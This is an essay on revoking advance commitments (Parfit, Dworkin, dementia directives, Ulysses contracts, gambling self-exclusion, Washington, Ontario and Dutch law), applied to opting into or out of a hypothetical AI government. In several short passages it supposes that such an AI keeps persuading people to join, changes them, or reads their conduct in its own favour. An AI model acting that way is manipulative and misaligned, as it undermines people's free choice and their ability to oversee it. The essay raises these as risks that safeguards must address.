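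To reach a conclusion about ethics, he adds the assumption that a morally important fact plausibly matters less when it holds to a lesser degree. For instance, people owe less to a distant cousin than to a sister. It is then plausible that a commitment binds a person less as their connection to the self who made it weakens, and may eventually not bind them at all.

If this is right, someone who signs a directive covering severe dementia is making decisions for a being they will have almost no connection to. Dresser was the first to raise this objection to advance directives. According to *Descendants and Advance Directives*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan named it "the slavery argument", because one person would control another's life.

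Buchanan (1988), in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem*, replies that severe dementia destroys some of the conditions for being a person, so it leaves no new person whose rights the directive could violate. Buchanan and Dan Brock later added that people have "something like a property right" in what remains when they stop being persons, as they do in their own corpses. That comparison is hard to apply to Margo, who is conscious and happy.

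Wijsbek and Nys reject the assumption that people are essentially persons. In their view, biology makes someone the same individual through life, so Mrs. Cornel was still Mrs. Cornel even though she was no longer the same person. Otherwise, they argue, severe enough dementia would bring a new human being into existence. The philosopher Jeff McMahan takes a position in between. He accepts that the same individual survives, but thinks that people have less reason to care about their own future as their psychological connection to it weakens.

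None of these replies supports enforcing an opt-out against a healthy ninety-year-old woman. If she is the same person who signed it, Dworkin's rule lets her change her mind because she is competent. If she is a different person, she is still clearly a person, and Buchanan and Brock agree that nobody may take control of another person's affairs. Either way, the assessor should let her revoke the opt-out.

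### The Russian nobleman

Parfit's own example of self-binding seems at first to support the opposite conclusion. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

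In middle age he does ask. His wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, that he no longer exists, and that no one else, including the cynical landowner, can release her from it.

Parfit distinguishes this case from those of Odysseus at the mast and a smoker who begs for cigarettes. Addiction and extraordinary temptation cloud people's judgement, so a friend can ignore their pleas without supposing that they have become someone else. But if the husband's judgement is clear, most people think he can release his wife from her promise. She can deny that he can only if she believes she made the promise to a different self.

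Under this theory, people who change greatly are less bound by their own old promises, but promises others made to them can become permanent, because the earlier self who could have released the promisers no longer exists. The ninety-year-old would be free of her opt-out, but a brother who promised never to let the AI near her might have to keep it away whatever she says.

In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) argues that Parfit cannot use the second effect without breaking his own rule that people can bind only their present selves. If the landowner is a different self, the young man was giving away somebody else's inheritance. Beck adds that after some twenty years the wife has probably changed too, so her promise may no longer bind her. She also did not make the promise only to the socialist in her husband, and because he still has many of the memories and traits of the man she married,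 he should keep some of the right to release her from it. Beck also argues that if the change amounts to the husband's death, she is now his widow and no longer the wife whose consent the document requires.

The story also appeals to readers largely because the young man is generous. In a later version, Parfit has him describe his future self as "corrupted". Suppose instead that a harsh young landowner made his wife promise never to let him free the peasants, and became kinder with age. Under the theory of successive selves, her promise would be just as binding, but few readers would want her to refuse him. Readers may be siding with the young socialist because they prefer his plan, and an assessor could easily make the same mistake about AI rule.

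### Authority that fades with time

Parfit gives no figures for how quickly people change, but an invented rate shows what fading authority would mean over a very long life. If a person's connection to the self who signed falls by 2% a year, then after t years the share that remains is

C(t) = 0.98ᵗ

The table also shows what happens if a fifth of the connection, perhaps a few lasting traits, never fades at all.

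| Years since signing | Everything fades by 2% a year | A fifth never fades |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 85% |
| 50 | 36% | 49% |
| 100 | 13% | 31% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 20% |

At the uniform rate, half the connection is gone after about 34 years. But the person in any year is still 98% connected to the person of the year before, so the change is never sudden, and Parfit's chain of continuity is intact even after five centuries.

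If the authority of a choice for or against AI rule depended on how connected the later person was to the one who made it, that authority would weaken gradually, with no fixed end date. An assessor might overrule a request to revoke the choice after one year but not after fifty. The choice would lose authority even if the person never asked to revoke it. A 500-year-old's original opt-out would have almost no authority left, but the AI could not treat that as consent. It would have to ask her, and if she still refused, that would be a new choice with full authority.

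A rule of this kind could also reward the AI for changing people. If opting in entitled people to certain protections, an AI that changed them quickly would end those protections sooner. The same measure would also count against idealized selves. After a thousand years of imagined thought, a woman's idealized self might have less connection to her than she has to herself at thirty. Defenders of coherent extrapolated volition could answer that idealized wishes matter because they are better informed, however weak their connection to the person.

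Many philosophers deny that the earlier person's authority depends on how psychologically connected they are to the later one. Wijsbek and Nys hold that being the same individual is a biological fact that doesn't fade. Dworkin thinks that people have an interest in their lives as a whole, including the parts they have forgotten. Beck objects that if Parfit were right, nobody could sincerely make a long-term promise, and marriage vows would need renewing. Parfit accepts some consequences like these. He suggests that a criminal who has changed greatly may deserve less punishment, which would help to justify time limits on prosecution. But he says only that his view makes such claims more plausible. Someone who accepted it could still believe that later selves inherit commitments, as children might inherit their parents'.

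The philosopher David DeGrazia proposes that people can strengthen their bond with a future self by seeing it as part of their life story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article objects that people can't choose how much concern they should have for their own future. The Russian tries to cut himself off from his later self by declaring that he will cease to exist if he loses his ideals. If such a declaration were enough, anyone could make an opt-out permanent by adding one to the form.

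A single percentage also combines things that may change at different rates, such as memories and convictions. The woman of ninety could forget her thirties entirely and still hold the convictions that made her opt out, or she could remember that decade in detail and find her old reasons absurd. Whether she still holds those reasons matters much more for an assessor than whether she remembers that time.

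### Authenticity and people who value their mania

Even if two selves are equally real, one might be truer to the person. Van Willigenburg (2005), in *Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts*, argues that these contracts protect psychiatric patients' authenticity rather than their control over themselves, which is how the contracts' defenders usually describe autonomy. Authenticity here means that a person's deepest concerns, the ones that make them who they are, continue to guide their life. On this view, P's directive is justified because he cares most about the life that mania keeps wrecking.

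Some people, like the Bipolar UK respondent who enjoyed mania, would say the opposite about themselves. In their 2023 review, Stephenson and colleagues list a challenge to personal identity among the reasons against self-binding directives. If someone's manic self is as much theirs as their calm one, a directive lets one overrule the other, and writing it first or in a better mood doesn't obviously justify that.

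Dworkin's account suggests a way to answer this without giving either self automatic priority. He argues that autonomy requires a capacity that lasts over time, because being autonomous means giving structure to a continuing life. P returns to much the same aims after every episode. He can plan for work, his family and the next episode when he is well, but when manic he cannot see that he is ill. That is a good reason to prefer his directive. But consider a composer who does her best work in mild mania and, when well, arranges her year around it. She endorses the mania when she is calm, so doctors who suppressed it in the name of authenticity would be overruling both her calm self and her manic one.

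Authenticity gives less predictable results for AI opt-outs. It favours releasing the neighbour who slowly gave up his beliefs, since they are no longer among his deepest concerns. It may also favour releasing the woman, even though her request comes from one terrible month, because she wants the AI's help for her sick child, and her love for the child may well be deeper than any opinion she has about government. An assessor who had to rank her concerns would probably rank them according to his own.

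### Losing capacity and outgrowing a choice

Wijsbek and Nys borrow a biblical comparison from the philosopher Govert den Hartogh to explain why dementia differs from other great changes in a person. When Saul, who persecuted Christians, became the apostle Paul, his old values stopped counting because he had revoked them. A person with dementia has lost sight of their old values and can no longer reconsider them, but has not revoked them, so den Hartogh thinks those values still apply.

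The same contrast explains why it matters that people adapt to disability. Someone who dreads life in a wheelchair may later find it better than they feared. They can compare the two lives and revise their view. A patient with severe dementia may come to enjoy watching *Teletubbies*, but cannot judge whether this is an improvement. Den Hartogh says the prospect of such happiness would be, for him, the culmination of the horror. Dresser and Jaworska would reply that the patient's enjoyment, or at least anything she still values, counts whether or not she can make the comparison.

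The table applies the main positions to Margo and to a healthy person changed by two centuries of life. The right-hand column is inference, since these philosophers were not writing about such long lives.

| Position | Margo | A healthy person after two centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Follow the directive | Follow the new choice |
| Dresser | Protect the life she enjoys | Follow the new choice |
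| Jaworska | Follow her present values, if she has any | Follow the new choice |
| The identity objection | The directive has little or no hold on her | Follow the new choice, though other people's promises may remain |
| Buchanan | Follow the directive if she is no longer a person | Follow the new choice |
| van Willigenburg | Follow it if it expresses her deepest concerns | Depends on which concerns are deepest now |

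They disagree sharply about Margo but hardly disagree about the healthy person. So their dispute over dementia offers very little support for holding competent people to an old opt-out or opt-in, however much those people have changed.

Enhancement could change a person as much in a week as others change in a century. But if it only improves memory and reasoning, it strengthens the case for siding with the later self. McMahan sides with the earlier self in dementia partly because that self is rational and autonomous and makes up most of the life. After such an enhancement, the later self would be more rational, and in a very long life it might also make up the larger part.

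An enhancement that directly altered what someone cared about would be harder to judge. Wijsbek and Nys insist that Paul actively revoked his old values and did not simply find himself with new ones. But if an implant rewrote a man's preferences while he slept, so that he went to bed opposed to AI rule and woke up in favour of it, he would simply have found himself with new values. He might pass any capacity test. Unlike a patient with dementia, he could look at his old reasons and say what was wrong with them, and an assessor should ask him to, but he would be judging them by the values the implant had given him. His request would have some of his earlier self's authority if he had chosen the implant to change his preferences, but if the AI had installed it for another purpose, it would be hard to call the change his own.

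The size of a change in someone's values is not a sign of incapacity. Dworkin comes close to treating it as one when he says that patients whose choices are radically discontinuous with their earlier values have "perhaps" lost the capacity for autonomy, but he is discussing dementia. Applied to healthy people, his remark would imply that every convert, including Paul, was incompetent.

A person who lives for decades outside the AI's rule may change very little. A farmer who opted out at thirty might have the same religion and the same neighbours at eighty, so on any theory his old choice keeps most of its authority. But if something completely different has replaced the AI he feared, he has a reason to reconsider even if he hasn't changed.

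The farmer might also develop dementia, and then his opt-out would work as a true advance directive. Suppose the AI can cure the disease, and he smiles and nods when his daughter offers him the treatment. If his directive specifically refused such a cure, Dworkin would leave him ill, even though the farmer could say after being cured what he thought of it. Dworkin's deranged Jehovah's Witness could also say, after recovering, what he thought of the transfusion, and Dworkin still holds that giving it would violate his autonomy. Jaworska would ask whether the farmer still cares about his daughter and his farm. If he does, those values are a reason to treat him that the old directive cannot cancel.

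## Choosing a rule for revocation

Lawmakers would have to write the rule for the farmer's case before he fell ill, and they would also need a rule for healthy people who change their minds. They could make the choice permanent or let people cancel it at will. They could also impose a waiting period, require proof of mental capacity, let the choice expire unless the person renews it, or make opting out easier than opting back in, or the reverse. Each of these six rules already exists in the law on psychiatric directives, research, personal data or gambling, and most of those laws combine several.

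### Never revocable

Missouri tried a permanent rule for gamblers. From 1996, they could put themselves on a list that barred them from the state's casinos for life. The advantage of such a rule is that nobody has to judge a person's reasons for wanting to leave the list, so even someone who argues as well as Jessica did when manic can't talk her way out.

In a 2010 study, Sarah Nelson and colleagues interviewed 113 people four to ten years after they had joined the list. Most had cut down their gambling. But half of those who had tried to enter a Missouri casino had gotten in, and the researchers gave more credit to the act of signing up than to enforcement. Casino staff sometimes fail to recognize people on the list, but an AI that controlled access to its own services presumably would not. A permanent opt-out would therefore be enforced even against people with good reason to break it.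 Missouri later let people apply to come off the list after five years.

A permanent rule fails anyone who changes their mind and never changes it back, like the neighbour who gave up his beliefs. The longer people live under the rule, the more of them will do this.

### Mill and Feinberg on giving up one's freedom

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the state should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. The usual reason for leaving people's choices alone is respect for their liberty, but someone who sells himself gives up all his future liberty in a single act. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free".

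The American philosopher Joel Feinberg replied in *Harm to Self* (1986) that this misunderstands what it is to be in charge of one's own life. A sovereign state exercises its sovereignty even when it merges with its neighbour and ceases to exist. If people are sovereign over themselves in the same way, they can give away their future freedom, and anyone who stops them for the sake of that freedom is overruling them. Feinberg also opposed having courts enforce slavery contracts, but he thought the problem was evidence. A choice this grave and final needs very strong proof that it is voluntary, and courts can seldom get such proof, so they may reasonably presume in every case that it is missing.

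Under an irrevocable opt-in covering all of life, a person could never again decide who governs them, which is the feature of voluntary slavery that Mill objected to. Unlike a slaveholder, the AI would not own anyone or live off their labour, and it might leave people more daily freedom than their present government does. The two cases are more alike on Pettit's view that unchecked power makes people unfree, however kindly the powerful behave. A lifelong opt-in covering only the reading of X-rays would not be slavery.

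Mill made another argument in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). People are usually the best judges of their own interests because they learn from experience. This reason does not apply when someone decides irrevocably about a distant future they have not experienced, and the decision is "not suffered to be reversed even after experience has condemned it". A first choice about AI rule fits this description almost exactly. Because the argument does not depend on the comparison with slavery, it also counts against a permanent opt-out.

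Mill and Feinberg could disagree about a man who has lived under the AI for thirty years, has renewed his opt-in every year, and now asks to make it permanent. He has the experience that Mill's economic argument requires, but Mill's argument in *On Liberty* would still rule out a permanent opt-in. Feinberg could accept the request if it was clearly voluntary. But the AI has been influencing the man for thirty years, so the people with the most experience would find it hardest to prove that they were choosing freely.

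Standing and Lawlor agree with Mill that a contract should not permanently remove options, but they think their proposal avoids his objection because it restricts patients only temporarily.

### Revocable at will

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of research ethics, allows people to withdraw from medical research at any time without giving a reason. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the same right over personal data that a company uses with their consent, and requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it.

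This rule needs no assessor, so nobody can bribe, mislead or frighten one. The man who gave up his beliefs would be released on the day he asked. But the rule would not protect P, who wrote his directive because he expected to reject it later, or the woman with the sick child, if she had wanted protection from a decision made in a bad month.

Withdrawal also does not undo what has already happened. Under the GDPR, anything a company lawfully did with a person's data before they withdrew consent stays lawful. A woman who left the AI's care after ten years could stop it from treating her, but it might still have her medical history and might already have used that history to predict what her relatives would do.

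Washington State Legislature's *Mental Health Advance Directives* (2023) makes revocation at will optional by requiring everyone who signs a directive to state whether they want to be able to revoke it while incapacitated. The legislature's stated reason is that people with these disorders disagree about this. The copy of the revocation section in Counsel Stack's *Washington § 71.32.080* (2026) still contains the choice.

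Washington also distinguishes between revoking a directive and waiving part of it. If a patient with capacity refuses a treatment that the directive accepts, the refusal counts for that occasion and the directive stays in force. Under a similar rule, the woman with the sick child could let the AI treat the child this month without cancelling an opt-out she will probably want again by spring. Someone who waived an opt-out every week would in effect have joined, so after a certain number of waivers an official should ask whether they still want the opt-out.

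### Revocable after a wait

British gamblers can bar themselves from all licensed gambling websites through a scheme called GAMSTOP. They choose a period of six months, one year or five years and cannot shorten it once it has started. When the period ends, the bar stays in place until they ask to have it lifted and then wait another 24 hours.

Like a permanent rule, a waiting period avoids arguments about people's reasons, but it eventually lets them revoke their decision. Someone who asks on impulse will usually drop the request during the wait, and doesn't have to learn whether anyone thought it foolish.

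Gamblers who want to get around such rules often manage it. In a study published in 2000, Robert Ladouceur and colleagues surveyed people who were excluding themselves from a Quebec casino. About a third of those who had done so before said they had gone back during the earlier ban. Being able to get around the ban makes self-exclusion less effective but also less dangerous, since a person who really needs an exception can find one. A waiting period that an AI enforced perfectly would need official exceptions instead.

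A waiting period most obviously fails when the need is urgent. Waiting six months to gamble isn't dangerous, but someone who has opted out of AI medicine may have a disease that needs treatment sooner. A delay is also no test of the wish to revoke if whatever caused that wish is still present when the delay ends.

### Revocable only with capacity

Three places use capacity to decide who may revoke, and they differ in who has to prove what.

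The strictest rule is in Ontario's *Substitute Decisions Act, 1992*, which lets people sign a power of attorney for personal care, a document that names someone to make decisions about their health and daily life. An ordinary one is easy to cancel because the signer only has to be able to understand whether the attorney really cares about their welfare and appreciate that they may need the attorney's help. A person can meet this test even if they are incapable of making the care decisions themselves.

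A stronger version works as a Ulysses contract. The signer can authorize the attorney to use reasonable force to take them to a place of treatment and keep them there, and can waive the right to have a tribunal review a finding that they lack capacity. These clauses take effect only if an assessor examines the signer within 30 days after signing and confirms that they have capacity and understand how hard the document will be to revoke. To revoke the document, the signer needs a new assessment, no more than 30 days old, that finds them capable of personal care.

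If the signer asks, the attorney must help arrange that assessment, unless an assessor has examined the signer in the previous six months. So a woman who is found incapable in January and recovers in March may have to arrange the next assessment herself, and she remains bound until she does.

Dutch law also makes revoking about as demanding as signing. The self-binding rules took effect on 1 January 2008, according to the Dutch health inspectorate (Inspectie voor de Gezondheidszorg) in its *Verslag van bevindingen met het instrument Zelfbinding*. In its explanation of the original bill, published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government said that the crisis cards patients already carried gave doctors no legal ground for overriding a patient's resistance. A new law replaced the rules in 2020.

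A consultation text on Internetconsultatie.nl, the Dutch government's site for public comment on bills, allows anyone aged sixteen or over to sign a directive if they can reasonably judge their own interests in the matter. The clinician in charge of their care and the institution's medical director must sign it too. The only rule for revocation is that the signing rules apply again. Slabbers, in *De Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg*, takes this to mean that patients may revoke the directive if they have capacity at the time. Read literally, this rule also means that patients who want to revoke the directive need the signatures of the people who would enforce it.

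Few people have had reason to test this. Dutch courts based about three care authorizations a month on self-binding directives in 2023, up from two, according to the health ministry's yearly statistics on compulsory care (Ministerie van VWS, *Ketenmonitor Wvggz 2023*, 2024). That is roughly one in 400 of the 15,655 authorizations they issued that year.

The figure leaves out people whose directives never reached a court. Clinicians apply for authorization only once compulsory care is necessary, according to the *Factsheet zelfverbindingsverklaring* (2020) from Fivoor, a Dutch care provider. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people for a Dutch study also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. A policy expert told them that for some patients "the mere fact that they had a self-binding directive was enough" to keep them in voluntary treatment.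 But the interviews also suggest that many clinicians have never heard of the directives, and that some who have see little advantage over simpler documents. The slow court procedure also puts people off. The consultation text would let clinicians begin temporary compulsory care as soon as the application reaches the court.

England and Wales make revocation much easier. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, people with capacity may withdraw an advance refusal of treatment at any time, even orally. The law presumes that adults have capacity, so anyone relying on the earlier refusal has to show that the person lacked capacity when withdrawing it. A refusal also becomes invalid if the person has done something clearly inconsistent with it. Advance requests for compulsory admission need no revocation rule, because they never bind the officials who decide on detention.

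An English case from 2003, *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust*, concerned a woman who grew up Muslim, became a Jehovah's Witness and signed a refusal of blood transfusions. She later got engaged to a Muslim man and promised to return to Islam. When she was too ill to speak, her father asked the court to allow a transfusion. The judge agreed that the refusal no longer stood and added that a clause making such a document irrevocable would be void.

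Under AI rule, revocation by conduct would help people who change their lives without updating a form. A man who had opted out, but then moved to a town the AI governs and used its clinic for years, could be treated as having opted back in. But an AI with an interest in the answer should not interpret his conduct, since it could treat a single clinic visit as revocation.

The three systems also differ in what happens when no assessment takes place. In Ontario the person stays bound, while in England they are free unless somebody proves otherwise. In Washington, staff must complete a new assessment within 120 hours of an inpatient's request, and if they miss the deadline, the law treats the patient as having capacity. This default would suit people who want to leave AI rule, because delays could not keep them under it. It could be dangerous for people who have opted out, since someone with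 dementia might come under AI rule just because an assessor failed to turn up. For both groups, it would be safer if a missed deadline left the person outside AI rule.

Assessors also make mistakes. Participants in the German study by Potthoff and colleagues feared that psychiatrists would wrongly judge some patients to lack the capacity to revoke and others to have it, and they suggested using more than one psychiatrist. The effect of adding a second assessor depends on how the two opinions are combined. Suppose each assessor independently misjudges 10% of the people who have capacity. If both assessors must find that a person has capacity before that person can revoke, 19% of capable people stay bound. If one such finding is enough, only 1% do, but people without capacity then have two chances of being wrongly allowed to revoke.

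A capacity rule protects against revocations caused by dementia, delirium or mania, but for healthy people such as the two neighbours it gives the same result as revocation at will.

### Expiring unless renewed

A Dutch self-binding directive must state how long it is valid. In Washington the signer can choose an expiry date or let the directive run indefinitely. Expiry dates help people who no longer endorse their choice but never get round to cancelling it, and they let the directive end without the signer having to confront anyone.

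But an expiry date can end a directive just when the person needs it, as it would if P's expired on the fourth day of a manic episode. Washington avoids this by keeping the directive in force until the person recovers, unless the directive lets them revoke it while incapacitated and they have done so. An opt-out could stay in force during dementia in the same way.

The consequences of expiry matter as much as its date. If the AI automatically governed everyone without a valid opt-out, anyone who forgot to file a form would lose their exemption. An expired opt-in should therefore end the AI's authority over the person. An expired opt-out should end only the person's commitment to stay out, leaving them outside the AI's authority but able to join more easily than before.

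Renewal can also turn a short binding into a permanent one, because someone who renews a yearly opt-in while living under the AI always decides from within its rule. Washington's law prevents a similar chain of hospital stays by limiting admission under a directive to 14 days in any 21. A patient could still spend two thirds of the year in hospital, but would have to leave at regular intervals. A binding opt-in could require a month outside AI rule every few years, although anyone who depends on the AI's medicine would have to keep receiving it during that month.

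### Easier in one direction

British gambling websites must promptly lower a customer's deposit limit on request, but before raising it they must wait 24 hours and then have the customer confirm the request. A gambler who raises the limit by mistake can lose the rent money, which is worse than missing an evening's entertainment because the limit was set too low.

The same reasoning usually favours making AI rule easy to leave and slower to enter, since someone who joins by mistake may never ask to leave. An easy exit also answers both of Mill's arguments, because people who can leave keep their liberty and can act on what they learn.

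English law has a comparable imbalance. It favors advance refusals over advance requests in order to protect people from interference, and this has little to do with which mistake is easier to correct. Under AI governance the two reasons can conflict. Someone who leaves in a panic while the AI is managing their transplant could die within days, and no later change of mind would help. A rule based on reversibility would delay that exit, while a rule based on freedom from interference would allow it, as hospitals already allow competent patients to refuse dialysis.

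Washington's law lets patients bind themselves but gives them an easy way out. Patients can choose to make their directive irrevocable while they are incapacitated. The directive then lets staff admit them and continue treatment even if they complain. But if they ask to leave the hospital and also act on that wish, for example by walking to the door, staff must discharge them and may not restrain them. The hospital can then keep them only under the separate law on civil commitment.

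### Weighing the two mistakes

An assessor can make two mistakes, which are to honour a passing wish or to refuse a lasting one. Let p be the chance that the change of mind is lasting, H the harm of honouring a passing wish and R the harm of refusing a lasting one. Honouring the request then has an expected harm of (1 − p) × H, and refusing it has an expected harm of p × R. Honouring is better when

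p > H ÷ (H + R)

The threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, 0.75 if honouring a passing wish is three times as bad as refusing a lasting one (H = 3R), and 0.25 if refusing a lasting wish is three times as bad as honouring a passing one (R = 3H).

An example with invented figures shows how waiting raises p. Of 1,000 people who ask to cancel an opt-out, 300 have changed their minds for good, so p starts at 0.30. The other 700 have passing wishes, and half of the remaining passing wishes disappear every 30 days. After 60 days, 175 of them are still asking, so p for anyone still asking is 300 ÷ 475, or 0.63. After 90 days it is 0.77, above the threshold of 0.75.

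The threshold compares honouring a request now with refusing it for good. An assessor who can keep waiting has a third option, which may be better than either. The table sets R at 1 and H at 3, and assumes that the harm of refusing a lasting wish builds up evenly over ten years, so a short delay causes little of it.

| Length of wait | Chance that a remaining request is lasting | Total harm per 1,000 people |
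|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 2,100 |
| 60 days | 0.63 | 530 |
| 90 days | 0.77 | 270 |
| 180 days | 0.96 | 48 |
| 270 days | Over 0.99 | 26 |
| 365 days | Over 0.99 | 30 |
| Forever | None honoured | 300 |

A wait of 90 days is only slightly better than refusing everybody, and the best wait is about nine months. After that, further delay harms people with lasting wishes more than it protects the few others still asking.

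The answer changes if the harm comes early. Suppose refusing a lasting wish is three times as bad as honouring a passing one, and all the harm falls in the first month because the person needs a treatment now. The threshold is then 0.25, and a request with a p of 0.30 exceeds it on the first day. If these people had to wait a month or more, they would get nothing they asked for.

Doctors do not make this calculation when a competent patient refuses dialysis. They accept the refusal even if they are nearly sure that the wish would pass and that the patient will die of it. Dworkin's view of the Jehovah's Witness who begs for blood has the same consequence. The formula therefore should not give an assessor power over anyone who merely seems likely to regret a decision. It makes most sense for people who knowingly asked for protection against their own later wishes. They could set the terms themselves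 when they sign an opt-out, choosing a wait of one month or nine, just as patients in Washington choose whether they can revoke their directives.

### When the cause of the wish persists

A waiting period separates lasting wishes from passing ones only if the passing ones fade. If the AI keeps persuading all 700 people whose wishes would otherwise fade, they will still be asking on day 90 and day 900, and p will stay at 0.30. An assessor who assumed that passing wishes halve every month would estimate p at 0.77 after 90 days and let everyone in.

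The result is not much better if only half of the 700 are under continuing pressure. After 90 days, the people still asking are 300 with lasting wishes, 350 whose wishes the pressure sustains, and about 44 whose wishes are fading. The chance that one of them has a lasting wish is 0.43. Even once all the fading wishes are gone, the chance is only 300 ÷ 650, or 0.46, so no waiting period reaches the threshold.

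Someone watching the totals might notice a problem, because about 694 of the original 1,000 people are still asking after 90 days, when only about 388 would be if wishes faded as expected. But the same total could mean that far more people had really changed their minds than anyone had assumed. To find out which, somebody would have to remove the pressure from some of them and see whether they kept asking.

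The pressure can also come from something other than the AI. The woman's child may stay ill for years, and her request would last just as long. It would be odd to hold that against her, because her reason for it continues too. The formula treats a wish as passing if it would end once its cause ended, but that is true of many sensible wishes, such as wanting an umbrella while it rains. Before using the formula, an assessor would have to decide whether the cause of a wish is a distortion or a reason, and waiting cannot show which it is.

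People with lasting wishes may also give up asking. If a fifth of those still asking dropped out each month, only about 154 of the 300 would remain after 90 days, and p would be 0.64 instead of 0.77. The rule would then refuse even those who persisted, and it would count those who dropped out as having changed their minds back.

### From weeks to a lifetime

A binding that is reasonable for two weeks can be indefensible for forty years, even if nothing else about it changes. Suppose that honouring a passing wish does a fixed harm of 3, because the person can soon reverse the mistake, while refusing a lasting wish does a harm of 0.5 for every month the person stays bound. For two weeks, R is about 0.25 and the threshold is 0.92, so the assessor may refuse almost anyone. For one year, R is 6 and the threshold falls to 0.33. For forty years, R is 240 and the threshold is about 0.01, so the assessor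 should release nearly everybody who asks.

This depends on H staying the same. If people who joined the AI could never leave, a passing wish to join would also do harm for forty years. At 1.5 a month, H would be 720 and the threshold would return to 0.75. A permanent opt-in for some people can therefore seem to justify a permanent opt-out for others. Making joining reversible would be better, because it removes the reason for both.

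Psychiatric laws keep bindings short or tie them to incapacity. Washington limits the length of admissions, and Dutch directives must set a maximum period for compulsory care. Ontario sets no maximum period for the powers in its strongest documents, but a signer who regains capacity can revoke them. None of these laws lets an old choice bind a competent adult for life. P's directive is easier to accept than a permanent binding because he will soon be well enough to cancel it.

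Short bindings also let people set limits based on experience, since nobody can foresee every limit they will want over the next forty years. Standing and Lawlor take up Dresser's suggestion that people state when others must set their directive aside. A patient might accept a night on a locked ward but want doctors to abandon the plan if it would mean tying him down. Someone with an opt-out could write that it should end if it would separate her from her children.

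Some long commitments are valuable partly because they are hard to leave, and other people may rely on them. Mill accepted that someone who encourages others to build their lives around a promise owes them something, even where the law should release the promiser. Someone leaving a community that had promised to live without AI might owe the other members a year's notice, or help in replacing the work he did. That is a reasonable condition for leaving, and much less demanding than staying for life.

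### Applying the rules to the four choices

Cancelling an opt-out is different from opting in, and a good rule would keep the two separate. If the AI governed only people who had accepted it, someone who cancelled an opt-out would be free to join, but would still have to make a valid choice to do so, with the information and independent support that this requires. If the AI governed everyone by default, cancelling would put someone under its authority at once, so the revocation form would need all the safeguards of an opt-in.

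| Choice | Suitable rule | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Revocable opt-in | The person may leave at will, in writing or by word of mouth | Someone may leave in a panic during treatment that is dangerous to interrupt |
| Binding opt-in | One domain only, a short fixed term, and release after a brief wait | The AI may influence each renewal |
| Revocable opt-out | The person may cancel at any time, then join by a separate valid choice | The steps take time, so urgent needs require a waiver |
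| Binding opt-out | A wait that the signer chose, an expiry date, and waivers for emergencies | The wait proves little if the cause of the wish continues |

A capacity test would be a useful addition to all four, but it should rarely be the only condition. The man who gambles away his savings has capacity on Saturday night, so a capacity rule would return his bank account as soon as he asked. He needs a rule that makes him wait until Monday. For P, who loses capacity for weeks, waiting until Monday would not help, so a capacity test is better.

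Two other provisions in Washington's law would make a binding opt-in safer. A patient's consent to admission holds only while the hospital substantially follows the patient's directive. Under a similar rule, an AI that exceeded its agreed role would lose its authority. The law also bars anyone from requiring a directive as a condition of insurance, treatment or discharge. If this applied to AI rule, a clinic could not require people to give up their right to leave that rule before it would see them.

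The binding opt-out in the table would treat the two neighbours differently without requiring an assessor to tell them apart. If both had chosen a nine-month wait, the woman could use a waiver to get her child treated, and by spring she would probably withdraw her request. The man would keep asking and could join at the end of the wait. He would lose nine months of a life he had good reason to want, a real loss but a much smaller one than being bound permanently. But if the AI had been talking to him throughout the wait, his persistence would show only that its influence had lasted, and the assessor would have to find out what it had said.
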